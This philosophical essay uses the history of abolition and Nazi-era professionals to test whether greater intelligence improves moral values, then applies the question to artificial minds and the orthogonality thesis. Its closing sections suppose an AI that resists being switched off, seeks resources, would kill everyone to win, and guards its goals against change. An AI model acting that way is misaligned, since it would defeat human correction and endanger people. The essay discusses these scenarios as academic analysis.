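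John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", had captained slave ships. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* describes how the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson opens a lecture on moral progress with his story. Newton was deeply religious but had no scruples about the trade at the time, and he looked back on it with horror only after abolitionists began to challenge it. He left the sea in 1754, spent decades as a clergyman, and published his attack on the trade in 1788. He had plenty of ability and time to reflect, but apparently needed other people to make him question what he had done.

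The movement spread quickly. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) describes a flood of pamphlets, poems, sermons and petitions, and a boycott of slave-grown sugar that crossed social and religious divisions. In 1792 the House of Commons voted to end the slave trade gradually, but the House of Lords delayed the measure, and a conservative backlash against the French Revolution then halted the campaign for years. In 1806 abolitionists got Parliament to ban much of the trade by presenting the ban as a wartime measure against enemy colonies. Parliament abolished the trade completely a year later. The emancipation act of 1833 paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation but did not compensate the people they had enslaved.

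### Values and interests in Parliament

In the working paper *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) studied who supported abolition. They collected about 12,000 petitions that towns sent to Parliament between 1788 and 1833. In 1833 alone, an estimated 20% of British men over 15 signed one. Industrialising places petitioned more. To test whether industry was the cause, they used the locations of coal deposits and fifteenth-century water mills, which long predated the campaign, to predict where industry would grow.

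MPs' financial interests affected their votes. MPs who owned slaves were more likely to oppose abolition, and those with manufacturing interests were more likely to support it. Only one manufacturer in Parliament had a link to plantations, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests, 15% of the gentry and 7% of the titled nobility.

Merchants were fairly neutral on abolition, while nobles seemed less supportive, though the nobles' difference from other MPs was not statistically significant. If only money had mattered, merchants should have opposed abolition more than nobles did. Figueroa and Fouka think values explain what money doesn't. In parliamentary speeches, manufacturers used more words about harm and fairness relative to loyalty and authority, even when the subject wasn't slavery, while nobles used fewer. The researchers measured this with a word list from modern psychology,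 which may fit the English of 1833 imperfectly.

On this account, industry gave more power to people who already disliked slavery and had little to lose by ending it. A society's dominant values can change in this way without anyone reasoning better or changing their mind.

The historian Eric Williams argued in 1944 that Britain turned against slavery because its sugar colonies had become less important to its economy. Seymour Drescher later replied that the slave trade was still profitable when Parliament banned it. Chaim Kaufmann and Robert Pape (1999) estimated that the campaign against the Atlantic slave trade cost Britain nearly 2% of its national income each year for 60 years. Few nations have paid so much to help foreigners. But Britain could afford it, and Animal Charity Evaluators points out that abolition did not threaten British society as a whole, whereas many people in the American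 South thought it threatened theirs.

British concern was also selective. British mills kept spinning cotton picked by enslaved Americans. In 1830 Richard Oastler complained to a Leeds newspaper that children worked 13 hours a day in Yorkshire mills, although the county prided itself on opposing slavery abroad. His argument was the kind of consistency reasoning Campbell and Kumar describe, and it helped start a campaign that led Parliament to limit children's factory hours in 1833.

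### Revolts

In 1791, enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, revolted rather than wait for their owners to be persuaded. Within two years they had forced French officials there to declare them free. When Napoleon tried to restore slavery, they defeated his army and founded Haiti.

Slave revolts in Britain's colonies failed militarily but affected opinion in Britain. After an uprising in Demerara in 1823, a colonial court sentenced the missionary John Smith to death. He died in prison, and British churchgoers were outraged. At the end of 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans joined a revolt led by Samuel Sharpe, a Baptist deacon. The rebels killed about 14 white people, and the authorities killed more than 500 of the rebels in return. Parliament passed the emancipation act less than two years later.

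Four months before the Jamaican revolt, Nat Turner led one in Virginia that killed about 55 white people. Virginia's legislators debated ending slavery, rejected a proposal to do so by 73 votes to 58, and then tightened the laws against black preachers and gatherings. Many of them owned slaves and all lived among enslaved people, while most British MPs were thousands of miles from any revolt. Both legislatures had heard the moral arguments, so their different decisions probably owed more to self-interest and fear than to how well they reasoned.

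### National honour

In Asterisk's *Making Sense of Moral Change*, the historian Christopher Brown traces the timing of British abolitionism to the American Revolution and its aftermath. The war made slavery a matter of national reputation. Samuel Johnson had asked in 1775 why the loudest "yelps for liberty" came from slave drivers, and Americans replied that British ships had brought the slaves. After Britain lost the war, opposing the slave trade gave it a way to show that it was still the more virtuous country.

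According to The New York Review of Books, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah argues in *The Honor Code* (2010) that a sudden change in ideas of honour explains the fairly rapid end of duelling in Britain, footbinding in China, and British slavery and the slave trade. People already knew the moral arguments against these practices, so he concludes that something else must have made them act. Britons who had never seen a plantation could feel ashamed of their country. Working people could also take slavery as an insult, because it treated manual labour as fit only for people without standing.

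Concern for national honour helps to explain why so many people with nothing to gain signed petitions against slavery. But something other than honour has to determine what is shameful. Spaniards and Brazilians also cared about national honour, yet slavery lasted into the 1880s in Cuba and Brazil. An appeal to honour seems to strengthen a moral judgement that enough people have already begun to make.

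### Educated defenders of slavery

People who defended slavery could also reason. British writers defended it with arguments from economics, law, history and the Bible, and some claimed to be humane. James Boswell, Samuel Johnson's biographer, wrote that abolishing the slave trade would be cruel to Africans, because he believed the trade saved many of them from a worse fate at home. According to the historian Larry Tise (1987), clergymen wrote close to half of the defences of slavery published in America.

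Defenders of slavery had an answer to the Golden Rule, the demand to treat others as you would wish them to treat you. In 1850 the South Carolina theologian James Henley Thornwell argued that it required a master to treat his slaves as he would think it right to be treated if he were a slave. On this reading the master had to be kind but didn't have to free anyone. By the same reasoning, a judge who would want to go free if he were the prisoner has no duty to acquit every criminal. The argument is bad because a slave has committed no crime, but someone who already believed that slavery was a proper station in life could find it convincing. Haidt's view that people reason mostly to defend what they already believe fits such cases well.

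In a 2015 lecture on American slavery, Anderson argued more broadly that abstract principles and requests to imagine oneself in the slave's place did little to correct slaveholders' biases, because each side applied them according to its own assumptions. In her view, powerful people seldom notice such biases on their own, so oppressed people have to contest their treatment through petitions, protests, escapes and revolts, which make their claims harder to ignore.

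Reasoning may still have mattered. Anderson (2014), in *The Quest for Free Labor*, describes emancipation as an experiment through which people could test moral principles, and thinks such experiments correct bias better when everyone affected helps to design and interpret them. In Jamaica, for example, sugar production fell after emancipation as many freed people left the plantations to farm for themselves. Planters called this a failure, but a freed woman who now grew her own food on her own land would have seen it as a success.

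Later reforms give some support to Anderson's emphasis on contention. Omar Wasow (2020) found that American counties near nonviolent civil rights protests in the 1960s became more likely to vote for the Democrats, the party then more associated with civil rights. But contention by those who benefit cannot fully explain moral reform, since animals and small children have gained some legal protection without petitioning anyone. British abolitionists also won over many people who were beyond the reach of any revolt.

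### Does wider concern need safety?

The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell give social and economic conditions a larger role in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018). They argue that human moral psychology is flexible, and that people tend to limit their concern to their own group when they see signs that outsiders bring violence or disease, or compete with them for scarce resources. Where life is safe and prosperous enough, people can develop more inclusive moralities, and good institutions can sustain them. The theory implies that concern will shrink again when people feel threatened, even if a demagogue invented the threat.

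Some events fit well with the idea that people treat others better when they feel safe. The British campaign against the slave trade stalled when revolution in France frightened the upper classes. In 1942, soon after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the United States imprisoned about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, most of them its own citizens, even though it was among the richest and best-educated countries in the world. Its government apologised and paid compensation in 1988, when there was no such threat.

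Other events fit Buchanan and Powell's theory less well. Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, while it was at war with Napoleon and average incomes were less than a tenth of what they are now. If safety and prosperity made abolition possible, low levels of both were enough. Wealth is also not sufficient, because the planters of the American South were among the richest people in their country. Buchanan and Powell could reply that planters lived in fear of revolt, but their theory would be hard to test if they could point to a threat wherever concern failed to widen.

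If they are right, the influence of reasoning depends on circumstances. The same person may follow an argument about foreigners' rights in peacetime and refuse to listen to it during a war.

### Did societies discover moral truths?

The philosopher Michael Huemer thinks none of these causes is enough. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he argues that societies have become more liberal over the centuries because liberal values are objectively correct and people have gradually recognised this. By "liberal" he means accepting that people are moral equals, respecting their dignity and opposing needless violence and coercion.

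Huemer argues mainly by ruling out other explanations. Genetic evolution is too slow to explain why Americans gave up racial segregation laws in the 1960s. Cultural explanations don't explain why so many cultures moved in the same direction. Economics might explain abolition, but the spread of democracy, votes for women and the end of judicial torture express the same moral outlook as abolition, and Huemer finds it implausible that unrelated causes produced them all by coincidence. In sciences such as astronomy, societies began with different beliefs and slowly converged on the truth, and he sees the same pattern in ethics.

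Huemer also describes how people could make these discoveries. Culture and self-interest bias everyone's moral beliefs, but they bias some people less than others. Less biased people notice some of their society's errors, though seldom all of them. In the seventeenth century, for example, John Locke argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists. Huemer thinks reformers tend to be more intelligent and reflective than average, so they argue better and more often hold influential positions. In his account, each generation moves a little closer to the truth, and the next can start from there.

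On this account, the injustice of slavery makes abolition predictable but does not have to cause anything. Similarly, someone who knows the right answer to a sum can predict that careful pupils will eventually agree on it, even though the answer has no effect on their brains.

The philosopher Jeroen Hopster replied that other causes explain the trend better. The changes Huemer describes were not independent, so it is no great coincidence that they went in the same direction. Opponents of slavery, racism and the subordination of women borrowed arguments and tactics from each other, and countries influenced each other through example, trade and force. Many societies also became richer, healthier and more industrial at about the same time. Hopster cites Nigel Pleasants, who argued that abolitionists succeeded only when wage labour offered a practical alternative to slavery. People had recognised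 that slavery was wrong long before then, so its wrongness cannot explain when it was abolished. Many reformers belonged to groups demanding fair treatment for themselves, and reformers were not mostly experts who had solved a difficult problem.

The history of abolition supports Hopster's point about independence. Brazil stopped importing slaves in 1850 after British warships entered its harbours, and the sultan of Zanzibar closed his slave market in 1873 under threat of a British blockade. Counting each country's reform as a separate discovery of the same truth therefore greatly overstates the evidence.

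One rival explanation is that security makes people liberal. Huemer had already objected that aristocrats were secure and oppressed everyone else. Robin Hanson gives a reason to doubt this objection in Overcoming Bias' *Testing Moral Progress*. A society's wealth can affect behaviour differently from an individual's. Rich societies have far fewer children than poor ones, for instance, even when rich and poor people within a society have about the same number. Perhaps people become more liberal when their whole society is rich, whatever their own income. Hanson also thinks history shows change more clearly than convergence, because opinions may vary as much now as they did thousands of years ago.

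Sauer also rejects the supposed convergence, but because he thinks societies agreed about basic values all along, so there was no initial disagreement to explain. He thinks moral progress happens mainly in institutions, which can preserve what one generation has learned and pass it on, and that this progress does not require objective moral facts.

Hopster's explanation of abolition seems better because it accounts for the timing and setbacks as well as the direction of change. It is compatible with moral truth, since wage labour and wider debate might have helped people see something that was already true. Hopster also thinks that the demand to treat like cases alike helped drive these reforms, and that historical experience often determined whether this demand widened or narrowed concern. Reasoning was therefore one cause among several, and its effect varied greatly with circumstances.

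## What does educated support for Nazism show?

Germany in 1933 had some of the world's best universities, and many of their graduates supported Hitler. Doctors joined the Nazi Party at a much higher rate than Germans in general, and several of the officials who organised the murder of Europe's Jews had doctorates. This refutes the claim that intelligence or education guarantees good values, but not the weaker claim that they make good values more likely. Testing that requires comparing educated or intelligent people with otherwise similar people who had less education or ability.

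### Aaronson's wartime argument

Aaronson, whose case against practical orthogonality relies on the moral benefits of education, thinks the Nazi era supports him. He acknowledges that some Nazis had PhDs and professorships, but calls them mostly "mediocrities, second-raters full of resentment for their first-rate colleagues". He cites the physicist Max Planck and the mathematician David Hilbert as first-rate colleagues who despised Nazism, and names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions. He also thinks the Allies won partly because their better morals attracted smarter and more thoughtful people. Dung, who defends the orthogonality thesis against this argument, restates the claim about scientists more strongly, writing that most outstanding researchers quickly left Germany and Austria and spoke out against Hitler.

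Most Nazi professors may have been mediocre, but that would not show that abler professors were less likely to join the party. Suppose a country has 1,000 professors, 20 of them first-rate, and half of each group joins the ruling party. The party will then have 10 first-rate professors and 490 others, so 98% of its professors will be second-rate even though ability made no difference to who joined. Aaronson needs evidence that first-rate professors joined at a lower rate than others of similar age, field and ancestry. Ancestry matters because the party did not admit Jews.

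Lists of brilliant Nazis are equally weak evidence against him. If the correlation between intelligence and moral concern were only 0.2, about a third of the most intelligent 2% of people would be below average in moral concern. In Germany, which had about 65 million people, that would be several hundred thousand, more than enough to run a murderous government.

### Doctors, professors and students

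Doctors are the best comparison. *The Lancet Commission on medicine, Nazism, and the Holocaust* (Czech, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2023) reports that 50 to 65% of German physicians had joined the Nazi party by 1945, a much higher proportion than in any other academic profession. The party then had nearly 9 million members, about 15% of Germans of voting age. Most doctors and most party members were men, which explains some of the difference. But even if every member had been a man, only about 30% of German men of voting age would have belonged.

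The rate among doctors is also high partly because the Nazis had forced Jewish doctors out of the profession. In early 1933 about one doctor in six was of Jewish descent. If we add them all back as non-members, the range falls to roughly 42 to 54%, which is still well above the rate for men.

Many doctors also helped to carry out Nazi policies. As Czech and colleagues describe, physicians helped to write the 1933 sterilisation law, under which surgeons and radiologists sterilised at least 310,000 people. Doctors, nurses and SS units later killed at least 230,000 psychiatric patients and disabled people. No psychiatrist had to take part in the killing, and some refused without apparent punishment. In 1939 Germany became one of the first countries to require medical students to study medical ethics. The course taught them to put the health of the German people above the interests of individual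 patients, so learning it could make them worse doctors.

Self-interest explains much of the doctors' enthusiasm. Many had lost income and feared losing their independence to health insurers, and the Nazis promised to remove their Jewish competitors. Jarausch (2012), in *The Perils of Professionalism*, found similar motives among lawyers, teachers and engineers. Universities had produced more graduates than there were jobs, and the Depression cut professional incomes. Professionals suffered less than other workers but reacted sharply, because they could no longer afford the way of life that went with their status. Jews made up about 16% of lawyers, so other lawyers had a lot to gain from their removal. *Why did so many German doctors join the Nazi Party early?* also considers psychological causes, such as the value doctors place on conformity and obedience to authority.

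These explanations suggest that professionals joined because of their position in society, not because education had made them crueller. But if education had substantially improved their values, we would expect it to have restrained them more.

Leading medical researchers don't seem to have been more resistant to Nazism than ordinary doctors. *Historical analysis of the directors of university institutes of pharmacology* found that at least 63% of directors in the Nazi period were party members, compared with an older estimate of 49% for all doctors. Membership may have helped them get their posts, though two directors who were not members kept theirs from 1933 to 1945. *Historical review*, a study of the German Neurological Society, found that 15 of the 27 Germans and Austrians the society made honorary members up to 1982 had belonged to the party. Honorary membership is an imperfect measure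 of ability, since former Nazis may have favoured each other. The psychiatrist Ernst Rüdin, who directed an internationally renowned research institute, advocated killing patients considered incurable.

Students moved towards Nazism before most of the country did. In the 1920s, ethnic nationalist and antisemitic groups came to dominate the national student union, and the few democratic and socialist student groups could do little to limit their influence (Vieten, 2013). The Nazi students' league took over the union's leadership in July 1931, although the Nazi party had won only 18% of the vote at the previous general election.

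Most students were young men from middle-class Protestant families, so their background may explain their support for Nazism better than their studies do. *The Anatomy of a Volkspartei* (Falter, 1999) discusses research that found the party drew members and voters from all classes. But Protestants were about twice as likely as Catholics to vote for the Nazis in 1932, even though Catholics were less likely to have gone to university. Catholics had their own political party, and many of their bishops had condemned Nazism. The norms of the Catholic community seem to have done more than education to keep people from voting for the Nazis.

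### Organisers, killers and defendants

In January 1942, fifteen officials met at Wannsee, in Berlin, to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews. Jasch and Kreutzmüller, in *The Participants*, report that ten had been to university and eight had doctorates, though a doctorate in law or philosophy was considerably easier to get then than it is now. *The participants of the Wannsee Conference* records that one of the eight, Josef Bühler, urged that the killing start in the part of Poland he helped govern.

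Commanders of the mobile killing units that followed the German army into the Soviet Union were often just as educated. Otto Rasch, who led one of the four main units, had two doctorates, and nine of the seventeen leaders of another unit had doctorates.

Only a few per cent of Germans had been to university, so graduates were greatly overrepresented in both groups. But governments recruit senior officials from graduates, and eight of the men at Wannsee had studied law, the usual training for such posts. A fair comparison would be with officials of the same rank who avoided taking part in the murders. Jasch and Kreutzmüller note that several participants joined the party out of opportunism after it had secured power. Like the intelligent players who cooperated when it benefited them, an able opportunist can recognise the winning side and join it without sharing its values.

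The prison psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave a German adaptation of a standard American intelligence test to the 21 leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. History Room (2021) lists scores ranging from 106 for Julius Streicher, who published an antisemitic newspaper, to 143 for Hjalmar Schacht, a former head of the central bank. The average was 128, and according to The Vintage News (2016), only about 2.2% of people score at least that high.

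People who run ministries, armies and banks are probably well above average in intelligence in most countries, so the scores mainly reflect the ability needed to reach high office. Wartime ministers in London or Washington might have scored just as well. Comparing the defendants with each other avoids this problem. Their average scores by verdict were as follows.

| Verdict | Defendants | Average score |
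|---|---|---|
| Acquitted | 3 | 136 |
| Prison | 7 | 128 |
| Death | 11 | 126 |

The pattern is what Aaronson would expect, but with only three acquittals it could easily be due to chance. More intelligent defendants may also have been better at distancing themselves from the worst crimes or defending themselves in court.

### The physicists

Aaronson's claim is most specific about physicists. Six Nobel laureates in physics without Jewish ancestry were living in Germany when Hitler took power, counting two who received their prizes later that year.

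| Physicist | Prize year | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Philipp Lenard | 1905 | Praised Hitler in print in 1924 and campaigned against "Jewish physics" |
| Max von Laue | 1914 | Stayed in Germany, openly defended Einstein's work and helped persecuted colleagues |
| Max Planck | 1918 | Stayed and headed Germany's main research organisation until 1937, but never joined the party |
| Johannes Stark | 1919 | Wrote the 1924 article with Lenard, joined the party in 1930 and became a leading science official |
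| Werner Heisenberg | 1932 | Never joined the party, but worked on nuclear research for the regime during the war |
| Erwin Schrödinger | 1933 | Left in 1933, but published a letter supporting Hitler in 1938 after Germany annexed Austria, where he was then working |

Two of the six, or a third, were committed Nazis. The rate of party membership among German men was at most about the same. Six people are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the result is compatible with an underlying rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. It gives no support to the idea that great physicists were better than other people, though it doesn't show that they were worse.

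Lenard and Stark partly fit Aaronson's description, because both resented Einstein's fame and rejected his theory of relativity. But both won Nobel Prizes, so it is odd to call them second-rate. If they count as second-rate because they were bitter and supported Hitler, then no first-rate physicist could have been a Nazi, and the claim is true by definition.

Jordan is a harder case for Aaronson. He helped found quantum mechanics with Heisenberg and Max Born, and he joined the Nazi Party in 1933, the year its race laws drove Born out of Germany. He also defended the modern physics that Lenard attacked, so an inability to keep up with better physicists doesn't explain why he became a Nazi.

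Heisenberg is a different kind of exception. He doesn't seem to have shared the Nazi party's ideology, but he was still useful to the regime. In 1937 an SS newspaper called him a "white Jew" for defending modern physics. Yet in December 1943 he lectured in occupied Kraków as a guest of Hans Frank, whose administration had taken part in the murder of Poland's Jews.

Planck's judgement was also better than his conduct. In 1933 he asked Hitler to spare Jewish scientists, and in 1935 he held a memorial for the Jewish-born chemist Fritz Haber although the education ministry had forbidden its employees to attend. But he advised colleagues against public protest and, after visibly hesitating, gave the Hitler salute at the opening of a research institute.

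Aaronson made a similar claim about philosophers. He said that Martin Heidegger, who joined the party in 1933, was the sort of philosopher he would expect to become a Nazi, and that the Allies had all the philosophers who wrote clearly. Gottlob Frege, who founded modern logic and wrote clearly, died in 1925, but his diary from 1924 shows sympathy for the far right and a wish to deprive Jews of political rights. The logician Gerhard Gentzen joined the Nazis' paramilitary wing in 1933.

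### Who left, and why

Many of the best scientists did leave Germany, but this supports Aaronson only if they left because they objected to Nazism. Jewish lecturers lost their jobs regardless of ability, so their dismissals are not evidence of how intelligence affects values.

Czech and colleagues report that the regime dismissed nearly a fifth of the academics who were working at universities in 1933, 80% of them for Jewish descent and 20% as political opponents. So about 4% of all academics were dismissed for their politics. This gives Aaronson some support, but 4% is not obviously a high rate of opposition, because 37% of voters had chosen the Social Democrats or Communists in November 1932.

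A few scientists gave up their positions on principle. James Franck, a Jewish physicist with a Nobel Prize, could have kept his professorship at Göttingen because he had fought in the First World War. He resigned in protest in April 1933, and 42 members of the university's teaching staff publicly accused him of helping Germany's enemies. The pharmacologist Otto Krayer, who wasn't Jewish, refused the chair of a Jewish colleague whom the government had removed. The authorities banned him from universities, and he left the country.

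Krayer's stand was unusual in his field. *The German Pharmacological Society during the Nazi regime (1933–1945)* identifies 47 of the society's 260 members in 1931 and 1932 as Jewish, and finds no public resistance by the society to their persecution. Dung's statement that most outstanding researchers quickly left and spoke out therefore combines a large group whom the Nazis persecuted with a much smaller group who chose to protest.

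The same problem affects Aaronson's list of 15 scientists who helped the Allies win. Eight, including Richard Feynman and Alan Turing, were born in the United States or Britain and were on their own country's side. The other seven came from continental Europe. Six had at least one parent of Jewish descent, and the seventh, Enrico Fermi, had a Jewish wife. All seven may have hated Nazism for good moral reasons, but it also threatened them or their families. One of the seven, Lise Meitner, refused to work on the atomic bomb.

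### What one war can show

Even if the better side won the war, one victory is weak evidence for a general rule. Suppose the more moral side would win 70% of wars if Aaronson is right and 50% if he is wrong. Someone who initially gave him a 50% chance of being right should raise it only to 58% after seeing one such victory. The same test would have given the opposite result in June 1940, when France surrendered.

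The Allies had other advantages, including more people, oil and factories. Soviet forces inflicted most of Germany's military losses, even though Stalin's government had not attracted great minds by treating them well. The geneticist Nikolai Vavilov, for example, died in a Soviet prison in 1943. Codebreakers such as Turing helped to defeat Germany, but the atomic bomb played no part because the Allies first tested one two months after Germany surrendered.

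Aaronson is right that Germany lost many excellent scientists through persecution and that the Allies benefited. But in that part of his argument, the causation runs from morality to intelligence, because a country that treats people decently can keep its scientists. This gives even a selfish ruler a reason not to persecute people whose skills he needs, but it doesn't show that becoming more intelligent would make him care about them.

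## Would the human pattern carry over to artificial minds?

Premise 3 of the argument is that whatever improves people's values as they reason would also operate in artificial minds. Whether it would depends on the cause. A machine that learned from human writing could easily absorb the norms of the people who wrote it. Sympathy came to humans through evolution, and a machine would have it only if its training produced something similar. Norms and the benefits of cooperation are the causes most likely to carry over, but their effects are the least reliable, since norms can be bad and cooperation lasts only while it benefits those involved.

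### What each explanation requires

Developers train artificial minds in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the rewarded actions. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of human writing. As Dung notes, developers then train commercial language models by reward as well, using people's judgements of their answers, so these systems combine the last two columns of the table below. Most of the table's entries are inferences, because the explanations were about people.

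| Explanation of the human pattern | What it requires of a mind | Training by reward | Training on human writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning extends evolved sympathy | Some concern for others, and a dislike of inconsistency | Produces concern only if the reward happens to favour it | Gives detailed knowledge of sympathy, and perhaps some sympathy |
| Repeated dealings reward cooperation | Aims that others can help or frustrate in future | Produces cooperation while others can affect the reward | Shows how cooperation works, but supplies no stake in it |
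| People absorb respected norms | The ability to detect norms and a motive to follow them | Teaches whatever norms the reward favours | Makes a mind very good at detecting norms |
| Safety and prosperity reduce hostility to outsiders | A defensive reaction that fades when threats do | Gives no obvious reason to have one | May lead a mind to imitate one |
| People recognise moral reasons as such | Moral truths, a way to find them and a tendency to act on them | May help a mind find them, without making it care | Supplies far more material for finding them |

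Sympathy is the hardest of these to take for granted. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Bostrom's remark that an intelligent social species might feel loyalty to its group or resent free-riders, while an artificial mind "need not care intrinsically about any of those things". His remark is about which minds are possible, and a developer could still reward a system for helping people, which might lead it to care about them. The developer would have to supply that initial concern, but reasoning could then extend it in the way Singer's escalator describes, because a machine that cared about its users could ask why other people's interests should count for less.

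Repeated dealings require much less. The philosopher Peter Railton argued in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020) that machines without feelings could still negotiate terms of cooperation and keep to them. He compared them to governments and companies, which are very good at solving problems, have no emotions of their own, and may have different aims from ours. People have learned to work with governments and companies by making agreements and building institutions that restrain them. This is a good reason to think cooperation with machines is possible, but few people would say companies become kinder as they become more capable.

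Railton also thinks a superintelligence should see that people are worth more to it as partners than as "peons or fodder". His own account of human success gives a reason to doubt this. He writes that cooperation let humans overrun the planet, while chimpanzees may disappear from the wild as their habitat shrinks. Humans became very good at cooperating with each other, but chimpanzees had little to offer them and no way to retaliate. People could be in the same position with machines that cooperate mainly with one another.

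Norm absorption suits language models best, because the writing they learn from is full of people's approval and disapproval. But a machine that merely absorbed norms would be no better than its teachers. Railton points out that three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures resist a rule from someone in authority if they think it harmful or unfair. A machine would need a similar capacity in order to reject a bad lesson, such as the one German medical students received in 1939.

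The explanation that moral progress comes from safety and prosperity seems least likely to apply to artificial minds. Buchanan and Powell think people become more generous when they no longer feel threatened. The mathematician Olle Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) describes the theory that continuing to exist and acquiring resources would help a machine achieve almost any final goal. If so, a machine might never stop seeking either, because a little more safety or computing power could always improve its chances of achieving its goal.

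Recognising moral reasons would carry over most widely, if it happens at all, because it wouldn't depend on a human childhood. *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that, given moral realism, intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, including moral ones, and these beliefs tend to affect their final goals, so a superintelligence would probably be moral. One reader objected that the strength of these tendencies is unknown, and that combining several of them doesn't make the conclusion probable. If three links each have a 70% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all three hold is only about 34%. Another reader suggested that morality is how life in a social species feels to its members. If so, a machine might have no morality like ours unless it was social and regarded us as part of its group.

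### Railton's case for entanglement

Railton's main proposal is that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to morally relevant features, such as whether an act will hurt someone, may have a common root. If so, developers could not remove a system's moral ability without damaging the rest of its intelligence. This would make a highly intelligent but morally blind machine unlikely, though not impossible.

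He draws much of his evidence from early childhood. A baby has to trust other people before she has any proof that they are reliable, because otherwise she could never learn whom to trust. In their second year, toddlers spontaneously try to help an adult who is struggling with a task, even a stranger who offers no reward. Children who are better at working out what other people think and want also get on better with other children, even when researchers control for other abilities.

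Adults seem to use the same general skills. Railton polled students in his ethics lectures about a trolley case in which you can save five people only by beckoning to a man across the track, who will step in front of the trolley and die. Between 60 and 70% said you should not beckon, though nobody has to push him. In another case, you wave five workers off the track, but a bystander misreads the wave, steps onto the track and is killed. Between 70 and 90% approved of waving. Most students said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton infers that people judge an act partly by imagining what sort of person would do it. He calls these informal polls only suggestive.

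He also cites research on psychopaths, who respond poorly to moral considerations and tend to have trouble with attention, self-control and foreseeing bad outcomes, even for themselves. This shows that moral and practical abilities can fail together in human brains. It is weak evidence about machines, because one disorder may damage two systems that develop together in people but need not do so in a computer.

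Railton acknowledges that manipulative people can be intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community is easier than building one. No known human society consists mainly of people who play trust games selfishly, and he thinks the communities that best increase their abilities together are the least selfish. He gives the example of self-driving cars, which would drive much better if they pooled what they learned than if each kept its data to itself to gain an advantage.

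This is a good argument about where human knowledge came from, but a language model gets the results of centuries of cooperation from its training text, without having to earn anyone's trust. It could become very knowledgeable while contributing nothing to the kind of community that produced the knowledge.

The proposal also explains understanding of other people better than it explains concern for them. Railton writes that a machine could do without human feelings if it modelled other people's states well and gave their goals weight for their own sake. Learning to predict people would teach a machine to model their states, but it doesn't require giving their goals weight, since a fraudster also needs to know what his victims want. Kiener notes in *Peter Railton's Uehiro Lectures 2022* that Railton is mainly concerned with the partly intelligent systems people already deal with, and that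 for these a good understanding of people would be valuable even without any guarantee about superintelligence.

### Could a superintelligence fail to question its goal?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that a mind able to outthink people at everything could also reconsider its goals. They think the usual argument that superintelligence is dangerous uses "intelligence" in two senses. The prediction that machines will escape human control is about general intelligence, which covers everything people can do. The claim that any level of intelligence can go with any goal is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving a given goal. An adult playing chess with a small child may use her general intelligence to decide that the point is for both to enjoy themselves, and let the child win.

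Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. People who fear such a machine suppose it could work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing everyone would improve its chances. Yet they assume it would never conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon see no principled reason why it could reach the first two conclusions but not the third.

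Aaronson has a similar but modest doubt about a paperclip maximiser that is an expert in moral philosophy. He accepts that it might never question its goal, and denies only that this would be "trivial". A person who spends years studying arguments about cruelty will usually find it hard not to think about her own behaviour, but she probably disliked cruelty before she started. An atheist can become an expert on Catholic doctrine without feeling any pull towards Mass, because his knowledge doesn't connect with anything he believes or wants.

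Häggström answers Müller and Cannon by distinguishing between considering a thought and accepting it, either of which they might mean when they call a thought "accessible" to a machine. A superintelligence could consider any thought that a person can, but it might not accept it. For example, greater intelligence makes people less likely to believe that the moon is made of green cheese, because the claim is false. Häggström suggests that "better" means "leads to more wins" to a program that cares only about Go. Under that definition, it is false that anything matters more than winning.

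The trouble with this reply is that a machine familiar with human ethics would know that people don't use "better" that way. Häggström anticipates this objection and considers definitions that don't refer to the machine's goal, such as the world's total pleasure minus its suffering. The machine could easily agree that killing everyone would reduce this total without wanting more pleasure or less suffering.

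Müller and Cannon recognise that a machine might see what is right and still not want to do it, but they think anyone who relies on this possibility needs to defend it. They also think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligence might accept them, though they don't advocate this view. A machine's capacity for moral reflection is therefore reassuring only if it leads to conclusions that people have reason to welcome.

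### Dung's defence of independent goals

Dung argues that Müller, Cannon and Railton all defend a link between intelligence and moral competence, which supporters of the orthogonality thesis can accept because the thesis is about final goals. A superintelligence might give the best possible answers to moral questions and write excellent ethics papers without being at all motivated to act on its answers.

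Moral internalists hold that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must have some motivation to avoid it. If they are right, and a superintelligence would discover moral truths, it seems to follow that it would want to act on them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism. They were divided on internalism, with 41% in favour and 45% against.

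But Dung argues that internalism would not help even if it were true, because internalism is about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. An internalist would say that a professor who writes brilliantly about duty but feels no inclination to do hers is not really making moral judgements, only using the words. The same would apply to a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then kills everyone, but denying that its statements are moral judgements would not prevent the killing.

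Dung then argues that a machine would judge a change of goal by the goal it has now, like the player who wants his team to win. A paperclip maximiser might expect to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only a thousand if it switches to protecting ecosystems. It would then keep its goal, however good the case for protecting ecosystems. This calculation isn't stupid or careless, and a more intelligent machine would make it more accurately.

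There are exceptions. In an example from Häggström, a more powerful machine threatens to smash the paperclip maximiser and destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of protecting ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other machine will maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser agrees because this results in more paperclips. It changes its final goal for a reason that its old goal supplied, so moral insight plays no part.

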